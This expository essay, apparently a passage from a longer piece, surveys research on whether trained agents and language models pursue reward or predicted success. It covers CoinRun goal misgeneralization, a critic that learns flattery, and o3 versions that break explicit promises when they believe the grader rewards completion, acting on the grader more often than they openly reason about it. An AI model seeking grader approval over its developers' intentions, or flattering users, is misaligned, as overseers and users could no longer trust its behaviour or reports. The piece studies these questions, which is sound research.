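An Alignment Forum series from January 2026 locates an agent's goals in its critic. Its post *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes an imagined chatbot in which an actor proposes a reply, a world model predicts the user's response, and a critic predicts the reward from the world model's internal state. If the predicted reward is high, the chatbot sends the reply, and otherwise the actor tries again. This resembles the chess network with its selection rule, so the chatbot will tend to bring about whatever the critic has learned to score highly. Steven Byrnes and Seth Herd, who both draw on neuroscience in writing about AI safety, defend related views of how human motivation works.

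The critic may learn a different standard from the one its developers intended. It might learn to score honesty by comparing a reply with what the world model represents as true, or with what the world model predicts the user believes. According to the series, the two comparisons are about equally simple, but the second predicts reward better because users sometimes reward falsehoods they believe and penalise truths they reject. Training the critic to predict reward accurately could therefore produce a chatbot that tells people what they already believe.

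A separate critic would at least give developers one place to look for a system's goals. The series concedes that current language models have no such critic and learn goal-directed reasoning starting from human text. If developers discard a PPO critic before releasing a model, the released model's goals can't be in that critic either.

Experiments with the video game CoinRun show that an actor can also acquire dispositions that its critic lacks. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

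The critic had not learned to value the coin either. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent continued through the wall in all 114 cases. The reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic valued being at the wall and the actor moved right.

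Supporters of the critic view can reply that this critic never chose moves and affected the actor only through training. An agent that chose its moves using the critic's estimates should have stopped at the wall. This reply seems correct, but it limits the view to systems that consult a critic when they act, such as those that use tree search. Supporters can also say that the actor's habits came from the critic's earlier judgements, but the way the actor extended those habits to new levels determined where the agent went.

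### Why reward may not be what a trained system pursues

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the related argument that deep reinforcement learning will not by default produce systems that primarily value the reward signal itself. Reinforcement learning uses reward to change a network's weights. If developers reward a robot for putting away trash, training strengthens the computations that were active when the reward arrived, such as those for recognising trash and picking it up. Turner also concludes that a reward function is not best understood as a statement of how good different outcomes are.

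Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If every rewarded goal is red, training favours agents that go to red things as much as it favours agents that seek reward. The CoinRun agent fits this argument well.

By the same argument, a policy can owe its behaviour to value estimates without containing any. PPO uses a critic's value estimates to train the policy, but it doesn't copy them into the policy. Similarly, Stockfish chooses moves by evaluating positions, but a network trained to imitate those moves need not evaluate positions in the same way.

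The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that Turner's thesis fails even for the simple training methods it was meant to cover, because of meta-learning. A network trained on many tasks can learn a procedure for learning, which may adjust the network's behaviour to the rewards it observes. Llama did this in the two-choice game when it used rewards listed in the prompt to find better moves. Language models also know what rewards and graders are before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen their reasoning about them. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than the original essay allowed.

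Philosophers face a similar question about people and animals. According to de Font Reaulx, whatever plays the role of reward in natural agents has to be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal, and it should also be something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. One thing may not be able to meet both demands.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, attribute goals to a system based on what it would do if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for blocking it, but the rock would not change size if the pipe were wider. Measures based only on what a system actually does can mistake such a rock for an agent.

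Their simplest example is a mouse that can step left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

and stepping left finds it with probability 0.30. If the cheese moves so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, a mouse that knows this steps left instead. That change in its decision rule is the evidence that it acts for the sake of the cheese.

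The same method separates ends from means. Normally the mouse also responds to how slippery the ice is. If an experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse knows this, it no longer has a reason to respond to the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a means to getting cheese. The mouse would still respond to changes in how it gets cheese, provided its choices could affect whether it gets any.

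Kenton and colleagues hold that a frozen policy like the chess player's is generally not an agent, because it cannot adapt to a change in what its actions do. If the rules changed so that the checkmated side won, the trained network would still give high predictions to moves that deliver checkmate, and the player would still make them. The training process and the network together would be an agent, because training under the new rules would produce new estimates and therefore a different player. A language model is a less clear case, because someone can describe the new rules in the prompt and the model may adapt without any change to its weights.

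Kenton and colleagues also analyse an actor and critic that make a single decision. The critic outputs a predicted reward $Q(a)$ for each action $a$. If the actor chooses $A$ and the actual reward is $R$, the two components have the utilities

$$\text{actor: } Q(A)\qquad\qquad \text{critic: } -\big(R-Q(A)\big)^2$$

The critic is optimised to predict accurately, and the actor to act on the critic's estimates. Neither utility directly rewards a high $R$, but together the two components steer towards it. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system did not aim to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the analyst includes. Whether a predictor has success as an objective therefore depends partly on which components the analyst counts as part of the system.

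### What a value estimate leaves out

Even when a value estimate guides a system's choices, its size is a poor indicator of the system's objective, because it combines how good an outcome is with how likely the current policy is to reach it. For example, a language model might estimate a 0.9 chance of solving an easy exercise and a 0.1 chance of proving an important theorem. It would pick the exercise if it chose problems by predicted success, but with the same estimates it would attempt the theorem if its objective gave enough weight to proving it.

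Value also rises at steps that are only means to success, and training can lead the policy to pursue such a step for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys on levels that had twice as many chests as keys. They then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

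Success also requires a standard. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, makes this explicit by attaching a goal $g$ to the value function. If the reward is 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere, then

$$V_g^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[s_t=g]\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

and the same state has a different value for each goal. The formula needs $g$ as an input and gives no reason to choose one goal over another. Gershman asks how an agent could choose its own goals and proposes that it favour those where it expects to do better than its current estimates. The discounted sum of its expected TD errors for a goal comes to

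$$U_g^{\pi}(s)=V_g^{\pi}(s)-\hat V_g^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose an agent scores each goal by the difference between the goal's true value and the agent's estimate of it. A familiar goal with a true value of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.9 scores zero. An unfamiliar goal with a true value of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.2 scores 0.3, so the agent pursues the unfamiliar goal even though it predicts less success there. A chess program usually does the opposite and picks the move with the highest estimated value.

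Every success predictor encodes a criterion for success, even if nothing pursues it. This is the best argument for thinking that predictors and objectives are closely related. The chess network contains nearly everything needed for grandmaster play, and the rule that puts it to use fits in one line. If a language model has an accurate estimate of success, training may need to add very little to make the model act on it. But it still has to be shown that the model does so. An election forecaster also needs a standard for who has won, and can apply it without caring about the result.

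### Does the estimate select actions?

For the chess player, we can answer this question by reading the code. If every prediction were set to 0.5, the player would have no basis for preferring one move to another, whereas the same change to the recorded predictions would affect only the record. For a learned policy, researchers need to experiment by changing the internal estimate and checking whether the model's choices change, not just whether it performs worse.

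An estimate can also guide actions without making success the objective. A model might stop writing when its estimate is high, which saves tokens, or ask for help when it is low. The chess rule that picks the move with a prediction nearest 0.5 depends on the estimates just as much as the rule that picks the move with the highest prediction. Researchers therefore need to find out whether the estimate affects the model's choices and, if so, in which direction.

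### Does altering the estimate redirect behaviour coherently?

Ruoss and colleagues altered their chess player's estimates to account for repeated positions. A game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position and cannot detect this. Before the player chose a move, a program therefore set the predicted chance of winning to 50 percent for any move that would cause such a draw. The same change leads a player that is ahead to avoid the draw and should lead one that is behind to seek it.

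If a chess program's value estimates supply its objective, then raising the estimates for moves that lose the queen should produce a program that gives up its queen but otherwise plays competently. Random errors in the estimates would only make it play worse. Researchers can look for the same effect in language models by checking whether changing the estimates makes a model pursue a different goal with the same skill.

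Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a test of this kind on versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. They used documents instead of a prompt because a model might disbelieve a preference stated in a prompt or recognise it as a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

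| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion (%) | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40 | 24 |
| Later in training | 87 | 9 |

The later version did whatever the documents described the grader as rewarding. Across 14 other coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the influence of either changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to documents in general.

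The experiment changed the model's beliefs about what counts as success, not its estimate of how likely success was. It is therefore good evidence that the grader's standard helped determine the model's actions, but it does not show whether the model estimated its chance of meeting that standard. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

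### Does the same criterion persist in new situations?

Several criteria can fit everything a system did in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. To find out whether it goes to doors or to red things, we would have to test it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on a real agent. They trained it to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time.

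A consistent choice of this kind is evidence of a stable criterion, though not of the intended one. The outcome also depends on how varied the training was. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere.

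Failure in a new situation can also mean that the system has lost its ability rather than its goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two cases by applying Orseau and colleagues' calculation to paths through a small grid. The calculation gave a 99.99 percent probability of being an agent to a policy that walked efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 7 percent to one that got stuck after starting from a new square.

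The chess model applies the same criterion across a wide range of positions. Its largest version solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, though only about 1 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. A language model may apply its criterion to a narrower range of inputs. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, since a model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but rely on other habits in ordinary conversation.

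## Do models choose actions because of the success they predict?

If a model uses its forecasts of success, they should affect its choices most clearly when failure has serious consequences. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering language models paid work with a penalty for failure.

### Accepting and declining contracts

The model played a software contractor and received nine job offers, one at a time. Each offer was for a short Python task that paid 1 dollar for correct code and cost 1 dollar for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success each time, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. All of this stayed in its context for later offers. Half the tasks came from a set that every model in the original test could solve, and half from a set that none could, so accepting everything or nothing would earn zero on average. The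 512 trials covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

Accepting a contract with a chance of success $p$ earns $2p-1$ dollars on average, so a model maximizing average profit would accept whenever $p$ was above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's actual threshold from its decisions. They grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far, then found the predicted chance of success that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones in each group. These thresholds matched nearly all of every model's decisions.

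The thresholds also reveal how much a model appears to value each dollar. At the threshold $p_T$, a rational agent with earnings $w$ and utility function $u$ is indifferent between accepting and declining:

$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

If the threshold is 0.75 when earnings are zero, and we set $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, then $u(-1)=-3$, so losing a dollar counts three times as much as gaining one. All the models tested were risk-averse.

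Barkan and colleagues concluded that the decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility, given the stated forecasts. Part of their evidence was that every utility function rose with earnings, but their equation guarantees this. It can be rearranged as

$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p_T}{p_T}\,\big[u(w)-u(w-1)\big]$$

so once one step is positive, any thresholds between 0 and 1 make all the others positive too. The evidence therefore rests on how consistently the models kept to their thresholds. Even that is easy for a model that accepts nearly everything. If it accepts 95 percent of contracts, a threshold of zero matches 95 percent of its decisions, whatever its forecasts are.

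Overconfidence limited the profits. A model that accepts a share $a$ of the solvable contracts and a share $b$ of the unsolvable ones earns $(a-b)/2$ dollars per contract on average, so a perfect forecaster would earn 0.50. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its forecasts after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. Its forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate and became no better at separating solvable from unsolvable tasks, so it earned more by acting on a distinction it could already make.

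Barkan and colleagues attribute the sharp fall in acceptance to risk aversion. The prompt could also explain the fall, because it instructed models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model could follow these instructions by raising its threshold for accepting contracts, without being risk-averse in general.

The prompt also told the model to maximise profit, so the researchers supplied the criterion for its choices. The experiment measured the model's estimates of success and how well its choices agreed with them. The researchers used only one payoff. If they had paid for incorrect code and charged for correct code, a model that was using its forecasts should have accepted the contracts it expected to fail.

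The agreement also does not prove that the forecasts caused the decisions. Each reply contained both, and a model already likely to accept could have written a high percentage to match. Researchers could check this by changing the percentage before the model writes its decision.

### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's activations as well as its choices. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid showing walls, its position and a goal square. They instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time.

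The researchers trained probes to predict what each square of the grid contained, using activations from just before the model began to reason. A small nonlinear network got about 70 percent of squares right, while a linear probe got 39 percent on 11-by-11 grids. The most likely positions for the agent and the goal in the decoded map were less than two squares off on average, but the map placed walls poorly.

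Another probe estimated the distance to the goal. This is the closest thing in the study to a success estimate, because positions farther from the goal have lower value in this task. After the model had reasoned, the best version of the probe was off by 2.7 steps on average. All versions accounted for only 36 to 47 percent of the variation in distance.

A decoder could also partly predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5 percent using those from after, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning were more informative, but the decoder got all five moves right only 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations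 from the general layout towards the next move.

They then asked whether the moves made sense on the decoded map, even where they were mistakes on the real one.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real grid (%) | Moves optimal on the decoded map (%) | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
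| 13 × 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

Arghal and colleagues take the last column as a sign that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Maps with the agent and goal shifted at random would provide a baseline. The real grid also explained the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every size. The decoded maps did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and goal, but extra candidates also make more moves count as optimal.

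The causal evidence is much weaker. The researchers made pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. They then used activation patching, which here meant copying activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the places where the probes had worked. Copying all layers at once did change it, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid description is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, the distance to it or the plan.

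The study measured information related to success and how well it matched the model's choices. It does not establish that the model used the decoded map or compared moves by their likelihood of success.

It does contain some evidence about which criterion the model applied. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. The model also solved every grid where it needed a key to open a door. When the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time.

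Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys bring progress. The prompt may have contributed, since it included a rule, in bold type, that the model had to pick up the key before opening the door. Either way, something besides reaching the goal quickly also guided its moves.

### Redirecting smaller agents

Researchers have had more success redirecting small agents by editing specific internal representations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. The researchers identified eleven channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, that tracked the cheese's position. Raising the activation at another position could draw the agent there. This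 gave them only limited control, partly because the network was also attracted to the corner itself.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) edited the plans of an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, without a built-in search procedure or model of the game. Linear probes could read from its activations where it would walk and which way it would push each box, several moves ahead. The plans improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving. Adding the probes' directions to the activations made the agent adopt a different plan and carry it out.

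Both studies show that the edited representation helps to determine actions, because after the edits the agents moved competently towards a new place or along a new route. If the edits had only damaged the network, the agents would have wandered or got stuck. A competent change in behaviour is better evidence of what a representation does than a fall in performance, such as the one researchers saw when they zeroed value-related activations in a Qwen model.

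Moving the apparent cheese changed the agent's target. Changing the Sokoban plan changed the route, but the aim was still to get boxes onto marked squares. The Sokoban edit therefore shows that the plan guides the moves, but not why the agent formed that plan.

Neither edit changed an estimate of success. An agent could use a learned rule to move towards a marker for the cheese without comparing its chances along different paths. To show that an agent chooses by predicted success, researchers would have to raise its estimate for one of two routes without changing its map or target, and find that it switches to that route.

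A successful edit also doesn't show that the agent has the same target elsewhere. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove the agents' behaviour there. They measured only behaviour, so their results are evidence about whether a criterion persists, not about whether the agents had an estimate of success.

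### Changing what a model believes the grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues changed o3's behavior by changing its beliefs, without having to find those beliefs in its activations. In the promise-breaking test from the previous section, the later version of o3 largely followed the preference that invented documents attributed to the grader, while the earlier version followed it much less.

The documents always give two parties, such as the grader and the users, opposite preferences so that a model can't satisfy both. Otherwise, a model that aims to help users might adopt the grader's preferred style because it infers that users share the preference. In preliminary tests, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

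For most of the tests, Højmark and colleagues chose matters of style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred double quotes and users single ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models responded, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Let $R_1$ be the rate of double quotes in the first copy and $R_2$ the rate in the second. The grader's influence is the difference in log-odds:

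$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive number means that the model is more likely to do something when it believes the grader rewards it. Log-odds make features with very different starting rates comparable. The formula gives the broken promises a value of about 0.7 in the earlier version of o3 and 4.2 in the later one. The belief that the grader rewarded completion therefore doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier version and multiplied them by 68 in the later one.

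Before receiving any documents, the later version already broke the promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewarded completion. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it predicted would earn reward. In the earlier version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

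They checked the method on copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, having trained each copy to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. They also tested a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

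Someone who read only a model's written reasoning would miss some of this behaviour. In separate tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent.

These experiments measured how beliefs about reward affect choices and tested whether the same criterion applied across a range of coding tasks. They did not measure a success estimate.

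Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic, which found that steering Claude Fable 5's activations against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward during training. This is closer to the maze edits, but general damage to the model could also lower reward.

The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may have changed its beliefs too little to affect its code. Højmark and colleagues had found that their models seldom recalled the new beliefs in some coding environments.

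### When should reward-seeking spread?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers one account of why training might strengthen reward-seeking. It treats training as a form of selection, in which a pattern of thinking becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern reinforced. The essay defines a reward-seeking motivation as a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to high reward. This is close to choosing actions by predicted success, but the definition is meant only as a description that helps to predict behaviour. It doesn't imply that the model has a coherent long-term goal or a distinct internal mechanism.

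Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, expresses such arguments mathematically. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

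Training in more varied environments weakens habits that work in only one environment, relative to the strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose training consists of 10,000 successful attempts, spread evenly across environments. A habit that works in only one environment can be reinforced up to 1,000 times if there are 10 environments, but at most 10 times if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

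The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In the model, even very rare reward-seeking reasoning becomes dominant by the end of training if the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when starting probability and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. This means each tenfold drop in starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

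But carefully following the developers' intentions also earns reward in every environment where the grader is accurate, so a variety of environments alone gives reward-seeking no advantage. The two strategies earn different amounts only where the grader rewards something the developers did not intend. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more environments cannot remove reward-seeking if a reward-seeking model keeps correctly predicting what the grader will reward, because it will score as well as a model with the intended aims.

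The grader's growing influence on o3 fits the prediction but doesn't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later versions from a single training run. Those versions differed in how much training they had received, not in how varied it was. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, then give each copy the conflicting documents about the grader. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, the copies with more varied training should side with the grader more often.
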